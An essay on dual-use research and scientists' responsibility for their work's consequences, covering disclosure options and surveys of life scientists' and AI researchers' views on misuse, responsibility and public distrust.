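# How scientists regard the social consequences of their work, and how dual-use research is disclosed

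## Open science, dual use and the responsibility of researchers

Dual-use research is research meant to do good whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm. A study of how a virus spreads may help people make vaccines or weapons, and a program that finds software flaws helps both those who fix them and those who exploit them. Governments, funders and journals have some say over such work, but the scientists who do it decide first, because they choose the question, see the result before anyone else and write the paper. Physicists faced such decisions over nuclear fission in 1939, as did molecular biologists over gene splicing in the 1970s, and AI researchers face them now. Their decisions depend partly on what their profession expects them to publish, and partly on how responsible they think they are for what other people do with their results.

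### Why scientists publish

The classic account of what scientists expect of one another is *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), in which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described four norms. Three require scientists to judge claims by the same impersonal tests whoever makes them, to keep private interest from distorting their work, and to suspend belief until the evidence is in. The fourth, which matters most for disclosure, is "communism", in the sense of common ownership. Under this norm, a finding belongs to the scientific community, and its discoverer keeps no special right to use it or dispose of it.

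Discoverers keep only the recognition for their findings, as Boyle does through the name of Boyle's law. Because recognition requires publication and goes to whoever is first, scientists hurry into print and quarrel over priority, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. Merton considered such quarrels a normal product of the system. He also thought that scientists treat secrecy as a fault even when nobody gains by it. His example is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist who left important discoveries unpublished. The novelist Aldous Huxley called him "selfish and anti-social". Merton made no exception for findings that might be dangerous, although he later added a footnote saying that Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into thinking about the social consequences of their work.

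Publication also lets other people check the work, which they cannot do if the inventor of a method keeps it back. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to the scrutiny of fellow experts, and saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than anyone else. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, made a similar point about honest mistakes in *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948). He wrote that an error in physics is not left for later generations to judge, because "the next issue of the journals will take care of it."

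Withholding results also hinders research, as the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained with a jigsaw puzzle. If several helpers have to finish a very large puzzle quickly, dividing the pieces among them and putting each helper in a separate room would be useless, since few of the pieces in any one room would fit together. The helpers do best side by side, where each can see every piece the others place and look for the next step it makes possible. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) argued that scientists work the same way by reading each other's results, and that in isolation they would soon run out of worthwhile problems.

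Scientists do not publish everything, despite the norm of openness. Merton inferred his norms from what scientists wrote and what made them indignant, not from counts of what they did, and he knew that patents conflicted with openness. Later critics proposed counter-norms, including secrecy. Still, the expectation of openness is real enough that researchers usually have to give a reason for withholding a result but not for publishing one.

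### Dual use and the choices between publishing and silence

*When All Research Is Dual Use*, a 2022 essay by Sam Weiss Evans in *Issues in Science and Technology*, opens with an example of how easily good research can be turned to harmful ends. Researchers at an American drug company had spent years building AI models that predict whether a molecule is toxic, so that chemists could avoid toxic ones. After a security conference invited them to talk about misuse, they set the models to look for toxicity instead. In under six hours, they had 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including known chemical weapons. The work was done entirely by computer, and nobody made any of the molecules. Although the researchers had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, they wrote of misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us."

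The case produced an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from spreading true information. The hazard can lie in a full recipe, a single step that others lacked, or the mere knowledge that something is possible. Unlike a dangerous substance, information cannot be locked up again once it has spread.

Policies for the life sciences single out a narrow class, dual-use research of concern, whose results someone could misuse directly and with grave effect. The US policy of 2012 defined this class by a list of pathogens and toxins and seven categories of experiment. Evans, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that all research is dual use and that lists direct attention to the dangers officials already know about. The drug company's software supports his objection, since rules built around pathogens would not have covered it. His wide definition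 does not help an editor decide which paper to hold back, but that is not really his aim. He wants scientists, funders and officials to stay alert to security throughout a project, which they can do while also restricting a few results.

For the results that do need care, publishing in full and saying nothing are only the two ends of a range. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, break a release down into what the researchers give out, when, and to whom. They also consider dropping a line of work before there is anything to release. The main options short of full publication look like this:

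| Option | What the researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Publish later, or in steps | Someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker first and publishes after time for a repair |
| Redaction | Publish the result without the details that would most help a misuser | Californian health researchers who reported a new botulinum toxin in 2013 left out its genetic sequence |
| Managed access | Give data, methods or models only to people they have checked | The US National Institutes of Health gives out many people's genetic data only to researchers whose requests a committee has approved, in this case to protect privacy |
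| Not doing the work | Drop a project, or join colleagues in a moratorium, an agreed halt | In 1974 molecular biologists put off certain gene-splicing experiments until they had discussed the risks |

The software practice in the first row is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Releasing a system in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse, is usually called staged release.

People who disagree about these options often share the same values and differ over facts. Whittlestone and Ovadya point to three such disagreements. The first is whether open release, which may arm a criminal, is riskier than restriction, which may leave a powerful technology with a few rich companies and countries. The second is whether holding back works if another group will soon find and release the same thing. It may still work if the delay gives defenders time to prepare. The third is how soon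 much more dangerous systems will arrive, and so whether it is worth practising restraint on harmless ones. The second question is the hardest for a single laboratory to answer. When any one of several teams can publish alone, the most optimistic team decides for all of them, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

### Who answers for the consequences

These options all assume that scientists ought to think about harm. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, denied that society could make this their duty. In a 1947 essay he wrote that in taking up the challenge of understanding nature "man can dare to accept no handicaps." Douglas (2003) quotes the line in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* and sets out Bridgman's argument that knowledge is of great value to society, but scientists can supply it only if nothing limits their questions or tools. A duty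 to consider social consequences would be such a limit, so on this view society should release them from it.

*Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the argument that scientists have no duty to consider the social consequences of their work. The strong version holds that knowledge outranks every other value. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, replies that if it did, parents would hand over their children for chemical testing, since the tests would teach us a great deal. The weak version grants that other things matter but holds that the duty would do more harm by preventing discoveries than it could avert. This version is harder to refute because it depends on losses that nobody has measured. Douglas's best counterexample is the first atomic test, in 1945. Before the test, the physicist Hans Bethe calculated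 whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, found that it could not, and the project went on. Considering the consequences hardly hindered the research in that case, though it will sometimes be a greater hindrance.

Bridgman's conduct was less absolute than his writing. Around 1939, according to Salem Press, he posted a statement on his laboratory door ending scientific exchange with totalitarian states, partly to make misuse harder. He also made high-pressure measurements for the bomb project. In 1946, before a nuclear test at Bikini Atoll, he warned Bethe that the public might turn against science if it learned that physicists had only a weak argument that the ocean would not explode. He called this "cause for greater concern than the blowing up of the ocean", reasoning that if the ocean did explode, no one would be left alive to mind. Jalloh explains this conduct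 by reading Bridgman as saying that only scientific values count *within* science, while the scientist remains free to weigh others as a citizen. That position is easier to defend, but it protects only the way scientists judge evidence and leaves open whether they should run a dangerous experiment or publish the details.

Polanyi defended the same freedom on practical grounds. He had helped to found the Society for Freedom in Science (1953), whose members had to agree that science can benefit society fully only when research and publication are free. He opposed British scientists who wanted to plan research for the public good. He argued that science moves by steps nobody can predict, each taken by the person best placed to see it, and that practical uses are even harder to predict because they depend on further discoveries. A central authority would replace those separate judgments with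 its own, and Polanyi held that it could "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but could not shape it.

Polanyi's favourite example of how hard it is to foresee the uses of science weakens his case. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio what technical use the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb was dropped seven months later. Einstein could not have foreseen it in 1905, but the staff at Los Alamos could have answered the question in January 1945. Polanyi could not because their work was secret. The uses of a result become easier to foresee as they get closer, and the decisions that matter for dual-use research tend to come late. Avoiding one particular harm also takes less foresight than planning a science for the general good. Polanyi expressly excluded industrial and government laboratories, where much dual-use work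 is done, from his argument, and he accepted that a society might stop a whole branch of research. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes his warnings about economic influence seriously but would moderate his main conclusions, which seems right.

Douglas begins with everyone's duty to avoid negligence and recklessness. A person who burns off a dry field without thinking about how the fire might spread is negligent, and one who sees the danger and goes ahead anyway is reckless. Both are to blame if the fire damages a neighbour's property. Some jobs do excuse people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Science has no such arrangement. Creating one would require overseers to follow each project throughout, with power to change any decision that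 carried a risk, and would leave scientists little independence. So scientists must either think about foreseeable harm themselves or let others control their work. Douglas expects most research to go ahead either way, sometimes with changes, and thinks it is very hard to justify forbidding a line of inquiry.

The strongest objection concerns the word "foreseeable". Oppenheimer held that no scientist can hope to judge what his work will finally do for other people, except that sound work will produce knowledge, and that attempts to take responsibility for the results had achieved very little. Douglas asks scientists to foresee only what a reasonable colleague would have foreseen, a test she thinks is easy enough to apply because scientists discuss the implications of their work all the time. Yet the drug company's researchers had years of relevant experience and missed the danger completely.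 If a whole field overlooks the same danger, comparing its members with one another excuses them all. The test needs some outside standard for what a field ought to teach its members to look for.

Politi (2024) notes in *The collective responsibilities of science* that scientists have duties to both knowledge and society but get no guidance on which to put first when the two conflict. Official opinion has nonetheless moved towards Douglas's position. In *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (2021), Douglas reports that recent statements of scientists' duties tie the freedom to do research to social responsibility, whereas the dominant view of the later twentieth century set them against each other. She adds that much of the oversight system still dates from when the older view prevailed.

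### Three ways of disregarding outside views

Scientists who take no account of what the public, security officials or ethicists think about their work may do so for quite different reasons.

Some researchers do not know that there is anything to worry about in their work, or that anyone is worried. The drug company's researchers did not know until they received the invitation. In Douglas's terms, the question is whether they were negligent, and the remedy is to tell researchers about the concerns sooner.

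Other scientists know about such worries and discount them. In *Physics Today* in 1956, George R. Harrison, dean of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, acknowledged that some "really intelligent people" had misgivings about how Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had handled the "terrible" truths of nuclear physics. Harrison replied that one cannot pick and choose among truths. Discounting a fear can be reasonable. Hans Bethe, for example, calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere before he dismissed the fear that it would. Discounting a fear is reckless when the risk is real and nothing justifies taking it. Scientists also find it easy to discount public fears if they accept the deficit model, the assumption that people distrust a technology because they do not understand it.

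Some scientists agree that the consequences of their work matter but regard them as someone else's job. In the University of Waterloo's *When should innovation take an ethical pause* (2014), Douglas described the attitude as "I just develop the technology" and society can decide how to use it. More information about the risk will not change what these scientists do, because they never denied the risk. They might act differently if a rule made the consequences their job, or if they saw evidence that nobody else was dealing with them.

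To distinguish these scientists, a survey has to ask what they have heard about misuse, what they think of it, and whom they expect to act, as well as whether they worry about it.

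## What life scientists say about the misuse of their work

In August 2007, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society, e-mailed an early, large survey on the misuse of research to 10,000 of its members in the life sciences. It asked how likely they thought bioterrorism was, who should prevent misuse, and whether they had changed their own work for fear of it. The AAAS ran the survey with the National Research Council, then the working arm of the US National Academies. The council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) reports the answers.

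Despite six reminders, only 1,570 people (15.7%) completed the questionnaire, and another 384 answered part of it. In the chapter *Approach*, the committee advised readers to treat the results as hypotheses. The AAAS had separated names from answers to protect its members' anonymity, so the committee could not determine how people who didn't respond differed from those who did.

The survey's respondents probably differed a good deal from other American life scientists. A quarter said they had at some time worked with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates because of the threat they pose to health or farming. Fewer than a tenth of American life scientists could legally have been working with them in 2007. Some respondents may have been thinking of work they did before registration began in 2002, or may have misunderstood the term, but people with a professional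 stake in biosecurity were probably also more likely to answer. Half the respondents had earned their highest degree at least 24 years earlier, so the survey poorly represents the students and young researchers who do much of the laboratory work.

### What they had heard

Among respondents who were doing or managing research at the time, 16% said their work had dual-use potential, according to the chapter *Results of the Survey*. A separate question described seven categories of experiment for which a federal advisory board wanted special review. Eighty-two people said their work fell into at least one category, but 30% of them did not call it dual-use. They had not necessarily overlooked a danger, because the board meant the categories to prompt a first look and did not assume that every experiment in them was dangerous. Some people may also not have read the description, which was long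 and technical.

The opposite mismatch was larger. Roughly three-quarters of the respondents who called their work dual-use placed it outside all seven categories. They may have been right to call it dual-use, since a published analysis of a possible attack on the American milk supply, for example, would have fitted none of the categories. Scientists and officials evidently meant different things by "dual-use", which makes the 16% hard to interpret.

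Between October 2004 and May 2005, Malcolm Dando, who works in peace studies, and the sociologist Brian Rappert led 25 discussions about the misuse of research in university life-science departments, all but one of them in the United Kingdom. They thought a questionnaire would work badly with people who had never considered the subject. They showed slides about real experiments and asked whether these should have been done and published. One was an Australian experiment that had unexpectedly made mousepox, a virus of mice, more lethal, which alarmed specialists in biological weapons. In *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences*, Dando and Rappert (2005) wrote that it would be extremely unusual for more than 10% of an audience to have heard of it.

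The departments that took part were volunteers. Dando and Rappert had approached 85 departments, according to *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC* (Rappert, Chevrier and Dando, 2006). But they held the seminars in the departments' regular slots, so they probably reached many people who would have ignored an e-mail about bioterrorism. Participants in later seminars in other European countries, South Africa and the United States showed similar ignorance. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) adds Australia, Argentina, Israel, Kenya, Uganda and Ukraine to the countries where researchers have found little awareness of dual-use risks.

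*Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research* (Engel-Glatter and Ienca, 2017) reports interviews with 19 microbiologists, virologists and cell biologists in Switzerland, all of whom knew about the dual-use debate. This is poor evidence that awareness had risen generally, because the interviewees worked with infectious agents and were interviewed between October 2012 and February 2013, during a worldwide argument over two papers on engineered bird flu. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) reports that at workshops for Swiss scientists, people who handled harmful pathogens, and some synthetic biologists, knew the issue well. Participants from other fields thought that awareness among their colleagues and students was low.

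The 19 interviewees knew about the dual-use debate, but almost none had applied it to their own work. They explained that their microbes were not very virulent or did not infect humans, or that they studied pathogens without trying to alter them. These reasons were reasonable, since none of their projects met the official definition of dual-use research of concern. Official reviewers have also found few cases. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014), the debate since 2003 had kept returning to the same few experiments, despite a huge increase in American spending on biodefence. Still, one Swiss interviewee recognised a dual-use side to the work only during the interview, and others might have too if they had looked harder.

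None of the 19 had received any training on dual-use issues, and most students seem to receive none either. For *The Dual-Use Education Gap* (2022), Vinke, Rais and Millett surveyed 192 people from 74 universities in 29 countries in 2018 to find out what life-science students knew about dual-use research that involves no pathogens. They concluded that universities had failed to build the subject into their teaching. Their study centred on iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology that asks teams to think about safety, so students elsewhere may well know less.

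In a more recent study, *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed researchers at one leading American university in early 2022. They invited 347 people, received 183 responses and kept 127 after removing those from people who had rushed or failed an attention check. One group was asked about laboratory accidents, another about deliberate misuse of the laboratory's materials, and a third about publishing information that helps someone do harm. Each group had 33 to 37 people. The share who had received formal training on the risk they were asked about was 70% in the first group, 13% in the second and 7% in the third.

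It is uncertain whether more training would change what scientists do. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (2025) reports that 15 iGEM teams identified dual-use risks in their own projects in 2021. Four of those teams had attended a workshop on the subject and 11 had not. The figures leave out teams that attended a workshop and identified no risks.

### How they judge the danger

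Respondents to the 2007 survey estimated, on average, a 28% chance that dual-use research would help someone commit an act of bioterrorism within five years, but half of them said 10% or less, and the most common answer was 5%. Three-quarters thought that attacks had been rare because terrorists preferred other means. Many of the Swiss interviewees agreed, and added that a small group would find it very hard to build the laboratory it needed.

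In the British seminars hardly anyone discussed the size of the danger. No participant explained how advances in biology might contribute to weapons, even to refute the idea. Participants argued that restraint was futile, because someone else would do the experiment and everyone with the right skills would soon know the result. Most treated the point as settled. Dando and Rappert tried to reopen it with a slide that compared the small sums spent on many tropical diseases with the money newly available for research on likely weapon agents. They meant to show that funders choose which science gets done. The slide tended to end the conversation, and they had more success raising the point later, after a participant had mentioned funding.

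Some participants also said that publication did little harm because other laboratories find it difficult to repeat an experiment from the published description. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that results spread to everyone automatically. If a paper alone is seldom enough to repeat the work, what its authors choose to add or leave out may matter.

Similarly, 40% of the American respondents thought that journal articles contained enough information for someone with college-level training in the life sciences to make a harmful biological agent, but only 21% wanted restrictions on publishing dual-use findings. Those who thought articles contained enough information were barely more likely than the rest to want restrictions. They may have believed that the information was already public, since half of all respondents thought the internet contained enough of it, or doubted that restrictions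 would work.

The policies they preferred also fitted poorly with their explanation of why attacks were rare. More of them cited terrorists' lack of knowledge (46%) than lack of access to pathogens and toxins (36%). Yet 47% favoured tighter limits on access to pathogens and toxins, far more than favoured any measure to control knowledge. One explanation is that many life scientists value open publication for its own sake. In three focus groups the organisers held before the survey, even scientists who considered misuse a pressing concern were reluctant to give up the open flow of information for more security.

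Scientists accept rules on dangerous materials. In 2008 the law professor Victoria Sutton surveyed researchers at federally funded biodefence centres. Of the 201 who replied, 93% agreed that the government should regulate select agents.

### Who should act

Most respondents in 2007 wanted scientists to manage the problem themselves. The chapter *Conclusions and Recommendations* reports that 87% said the scientist leading a project should make the first assessment of its dual-use potential, and 82% wanted professional societies to have codes of conduct. Only 26% wanted more federal oversight. Support was about as low for three controls on knowledge: government classification of findings (28%), altering or removing methods before publication (22%) and rules restricting publication (21%).

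The answer options exaggerate this contrast a little. The question about codes offered only yes, no or don't know, while the question about federal oversight also offered a neutral option, which 27% chose. Even so, 46% opposed more federal oversight, and more than half opposed restrictions on publication. Respondents who called their own work dual-use were slightly less supportive of federal oversight than the others.

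Respondents could approve of a code without having read one, so the 82% figure shows general goodwill towards self-regulation but is weak evidence of how many scientists would follow a code. Two-thirds did not know whether any society they belonged to had a code that covered dual-use research, and 85 people named the AAAS, which had no code. More than two-thirds did not know whether journals in their field asked reviewers to look for dual-use potential, although *Science* and the *Nature* journals had policies on such papers. Only 1% had ever alerted an editor to a manuscript they thought might threaten national security.

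Swiss scientists were willing to accept some regulation if scientific institutions ran it and it involved little paperwork. Most of the interviewees opposed removing the methods section from sensitive papers because they thought a competent scientist could work out the methods anyway. Most did not think that scientists should answer for later misuse of their results, and one compared them with the inventors of the car, who are not to blame for road deaths. But another said that if something went wrong, "it would clearly be my responsibility". Participants at the Swiss workshops welcomed more education but considered a formal code of conduct too restrictive.

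Greene and colleagues asked researchers how often a typical scientist in their field should consider a given risk, and how often they considered it themselves. Nearly everyone thought a typical scientist should do so at least once a year. Of the 31 people who answered both questions about deliberate misuse, two considered it at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should. For harmful information, eight of 28 did. Among students, postdoctoral researchers and staff, the most common answer for both risks was that they had never or almost never considered them. Yet 82% of the group asked about deliberate misuse, and 93% of the group asked about harmful information, agreed at least slightly that considering the risk was unofficially their responsibility.

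The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The numbers are small, a survey about risk may prompt people to name a stricter standard than they hold, and most participants thought that their laboratories could do little or no harm even if they were careless. The existence of the gap is less doubtful, because people also tend to overstate their own diligence, and the scientists who never replied were probably no more attentive.

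Career pressure may explain part of the gap. Most participants thought it discouraged scientists from spending time on such risks, and only seven thought it encouraged them to. British participants had said much the same 17 years earlier. One of the organisers suggested that the rule was now "publicise or perish", and everyone in the room agreed.

Faculty members came closer to meeting their own standards than junior researchers did. Almost everyone over 40 in the sample was on the faculty and almost nobody younger was, so the effects of age and rank can't be separated. Either way, because its respondents were older, the 2007 survey probably overstates how attentive American life scientists as a whole were.

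### Scientists who held back

The 2007 survey also produced a result that points the other way. Of the 1,744 people who answered the question, 260 (15%) said that they had changed how they conducted or managed research because they feared that someone might use it for bioterrorism. They could report more than one change:

| Change | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about their research | 156 | 9% |
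| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Left a research area altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

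Most of the committee had not expected so many American life scientists to have dropped research, altered collaborations or held back results for security reasons. The best-known earlier figure came from the American Society for Microbiology, whose journals had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use problems. Authors had modified four of them, and two others went unpublished because the authors would not give their full methods. Specialists had also underestimated the number of scientists making such changes. At a biosecurity conference in Budapest in 2008, 43 of 59 people guessed that it was fewer than ten.

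Self-selection could easily have inflated the 15%, but it does not affect the number of people who reported a change. Even if nobody else among the members with working e-mail addresses had changed anything, the share would still be just under 3%. If they answered truthfully, the 69 people who had dropped a project or experiment are enough to prove most of the Budapest audience wrong.

It is harder to judge whether these scientists were right to hold back. Ronald Atlas, who chaired the committee, said in *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009) that the changes might be a responsible reaction to the risk, but that it was also possible that "some scientists are overreacting to the perceived threat". He meant scientists who broke off collaborations or kept foreigners out of their laboratories. A few respondents had written that foreign students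 and researchers were a security risk, and one called their access to academic laboratories the largest threat. The committee found such remarks disturbing but could not tell how many people shared the view.

Regulations may have prompted some of these decisions. American rules already barred citizens of certain countries from handling select agents, and the National Institutes of Health restricted foreign collaboration on them. All 28 scientists in an earlier survey about those rules had given up at least one project because of them. The 2007 questionnaire asked only about changes that people had made for fear of misuse, but some scientists might also have counted dropping a foreign partner to comply with the law.

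The answers give some support to both of Atlas's readings. Of the respondents who called their current work dual-use, 38% had made a change, compared with 11% of the others, so restraint was more common where there was more reason for it. But the second group was so much larger that it included more of the people who had made a change. Some of them may have described their work as harmless because they had already abandoned the risky part. Others may have been guarding against a danger they did not see in their own research. The survey had no question about what they had given up, so it cannot show how many overreacted.

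The most common precaution is to say less about one's work. This has a drawback even when the fear of misuse is justified, because colleagues cannot point out the dangers of work they have not heard about. Laboratory meetings do not seem to make up for this. In the 2022 survey, large majorities said theirs never or almost never dealt with misuse or harmful information.

Many of the changes reported in 2007 came well before there was a manuscript to submit, when scientists also find it easiest to change course. Greene and colleagues asked one group how burdensome dealing with information risks would be at different stages of a project. On a scale from one to five, the average rose from 2.4 during design to 3.3 during writing and publication. By then, scientists have a finished result and a career that depends on publishing it. One British participant imagined the mousepox researchers in that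 position and thought they probably knew they should "sit on it", but would probably publish because they had put a lot of work into the experiment.

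## What AI researchers say and write about the consequences of their work

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers in 92 countries about the benefits and dangers of AI, who should be responsible for its effects, and how the public should be involved in its development. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the researchers tended to hold the deficit model, which attributes public distrust to ignorance. They wanted the public to take part once a technology is ready for use, but not when researchers are deciding what to build. They also wanted AI to reflect human values, but paid little attention to social science, which studies what people value.

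For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 43,325 papers on AI posted to an online repository since 2020 and e-mailed a random selection of 99,516 of their authors. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. Even the 2007 survey of American life scientists had a higher response rate.

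Researchers who answered a questionnaire about AI and society are probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. If even the respondents gave little attention to social science, AI researchers as a whole probably give it less. The sample is also weak evidence about the people who decide what happens to the most powerful models, because a few large companies build those models and 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The questionnaire was in English, and only 8% of the respondents who named a country worked in China.

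The answers are also old for this field. The team collected them before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering (Tech Brew, *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 2025).

### Whether public distrust comes from ignorance

The UCL team found that researchers in universities, companies and the public sector were about equally likely to agree that most people fail to understand the potential risks of AI, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Researchers in companies were more likely than the rest to agree that the public worries too much.

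Only the third statement comes close to the deficit model. A researcher can believe that most people misunderstand the risks of AI and conclude that they worry too little. Many respondents did care about public ignorance, though. The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 5.4% of the 3,718 answers concerned people who misunderstand the technology. One respondent complained of "the inability of people to recognize that current AI is not intelligent". Only 0.1%, or about four answers, concerned the public's lack of a say in how AI is governed.

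To see how far researchers and the public really differ, the team compared its results with British polls from 2023:

| Opinion | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks or balance them | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |
| Companies should train AI only on work whose creators have given explicit permission | 47% in universities, 43% in industry | 37% |

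The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world and answered a year after the public did, although researchers in the UK gave broadly similar answers to the rest. On training data, the researchers look stricter than the public partly because 5% of them answered "don't know", compared with a quarter of the public.

AI researchers and the public disagreed much less about harms than about benefits. Given a list of possible harms, both groups most often picked disinformation (77% of researchers), the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social contact.

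This agreement is partial evidence against the deficit model. If people feared AI because they did not understand it, experts should have picked different harms. But both groups chose from the same list, and neither had to say how likely or serious each harm was. A researcher might tick "cybercrime" and think it a minor nuisance. Still, researchers who share the public's three leading concerns cannot easily dismiss them as confusion.

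Researchers who are optimistic about AI may still see considerable danger in it. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), whose study O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public, and grouped people by how they rated both the risks and the benefits of AI. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, rated both as high, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public, while sceptics made up 9.5% of scientists and 25.3% of the public. Many of the scientists in the largest group would appear to be optimists in a survey that asked only whether benefits outweigh risks.

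Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States in late 2024, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 conferences. The experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so Pew did not weight the experts' answers, and its figures describe only the people who replied.

British polling gives a more direct reason to doubt that more information would end distrust of AI. The Royal Institution's *What do the UK public really think about science?* reports that people who feel better informed about a technology have usually felt more positive about it. AI is an exception, because many adults say they feel relatively informed about it, yet 33% think the benefits outweigh the risks and 36% think the opposite. A defender of the deficit model could reply that these people overestimate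 how much they know, but the same objection would apply to the technologies that people like.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a national panel of adults from 2023 to 2025. The survey covered credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively overall because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences, which the survey counted as part of prudence. Political ideology mattered much less than it did for climate science. Teaching people how neural networks work would not answer their concern, which is about whether researchers think ahead.

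### Who should answer for the effects

Two-thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. This surprised the UCL team, who had expected researchers to pass responsibility on to users. The respondents' position was also stronger than that of most of the Swiss life scientists.

In answers to the open question, however, the most common worries were malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%). Together with overuse and uncritical use, they appeared in nearly a quarter of the answers. All four concern what people do with AI after it leaves the laboratory. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence here of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for how it is used. That would also explain why researchers wanted the public to take part downstream, since under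 this division the public has no particular reason to be involved in the research itself.

The same people could hold both views. The survey question referred to "the people who create AI systems", and a university researcher who proves theorems about learning, or tests models that others have built, may take that to mean OpenAI or Google. Such a researcher can agree that creators are responsible without accepting any new duty. A better test would be to ask respondents what they had changed in their own work, as the life scientists were asked in 2007.

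The answers about misuse were also vague. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading and sorting the thousands of replies as the team's main coder. Few respondents who worried about misuse described a particular case, and it was often unclear whether they meant deliberate harm or careless use. One wrote that AI is "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands". A researcher who thinks of the danger in those terms will have trouble telling which of their own papers or models needs care.

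AI researchers take firmer positions when they know how the work will be used and by whom. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 they contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed their working on military logistics. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in public.

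Saying in a questionnaire that one would resign carries no risk, and fewer people would probably do it. But some AI workers had already taken a public stand. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a US military project that used AI to analyse images. They knew who the customer was, and Google could withdraw from the project, whereas someone who publishes a general method doesn't know who will use it or how, and can't take it back.

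Some UCL respondents worried about the technology itself and the people who develop it, citing hype (5.1%), the concentration of power (3.9%), models that nobody can explain (3.8%) and the pursuit of profit (3.2%). A majority of respondents thought industry had too much influence over the priorities of AI research. They favoured more government funding for AI in health and education and were much less keen on military AI. So they were willing to judge what the field should work on, but they seem to have regarded this as a matter for researchers and funders more than for the public.

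Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to public debate, in which such warnings are prominent. The figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. Separate categories covered alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together, these worries could account for up to about a tenth of the answers, roughly as many as misuse. The question also asked for only one worry, so someone who named disinformation in 2024 may also have been quite worried about losing control of AI.

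The ranking also depends on the sample, which was 81% male. Bias was named by 8% of women and 4% of men, so it would have ranked higher in a more balanced sample. Pew Research Center also found that men and women among the AI experts it surveyed sometimes held different views.

The UCL team interprets the spread of answers as support for a hypothesis from the sociology of technology called "distance lends enchantment". According to this hypothesis, the people who develop a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed, such as managers and promoters. The survey shows that AI researchers disagree with one another, but it cannot show that they are less certain than company leaders or promoters, because the team did not survey those groups separately.

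### Speed and inevitability

Many AI researchers believe their field will go ahead no matter who holds back, as British life scientists had said of individual experiments. Just over half of the UCL respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. The team did not define the term, but it usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.

Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable). The few who named those dangers may not have been the ones who wanted speed. But one person could hold both views without contradiction, because if a technology is coming whatever anyone does, slowing down may seem only to give the lead to somebody less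 careful. That argument fails if researchers can slow down together, so it matters a great deal whether they think coordination is possible.

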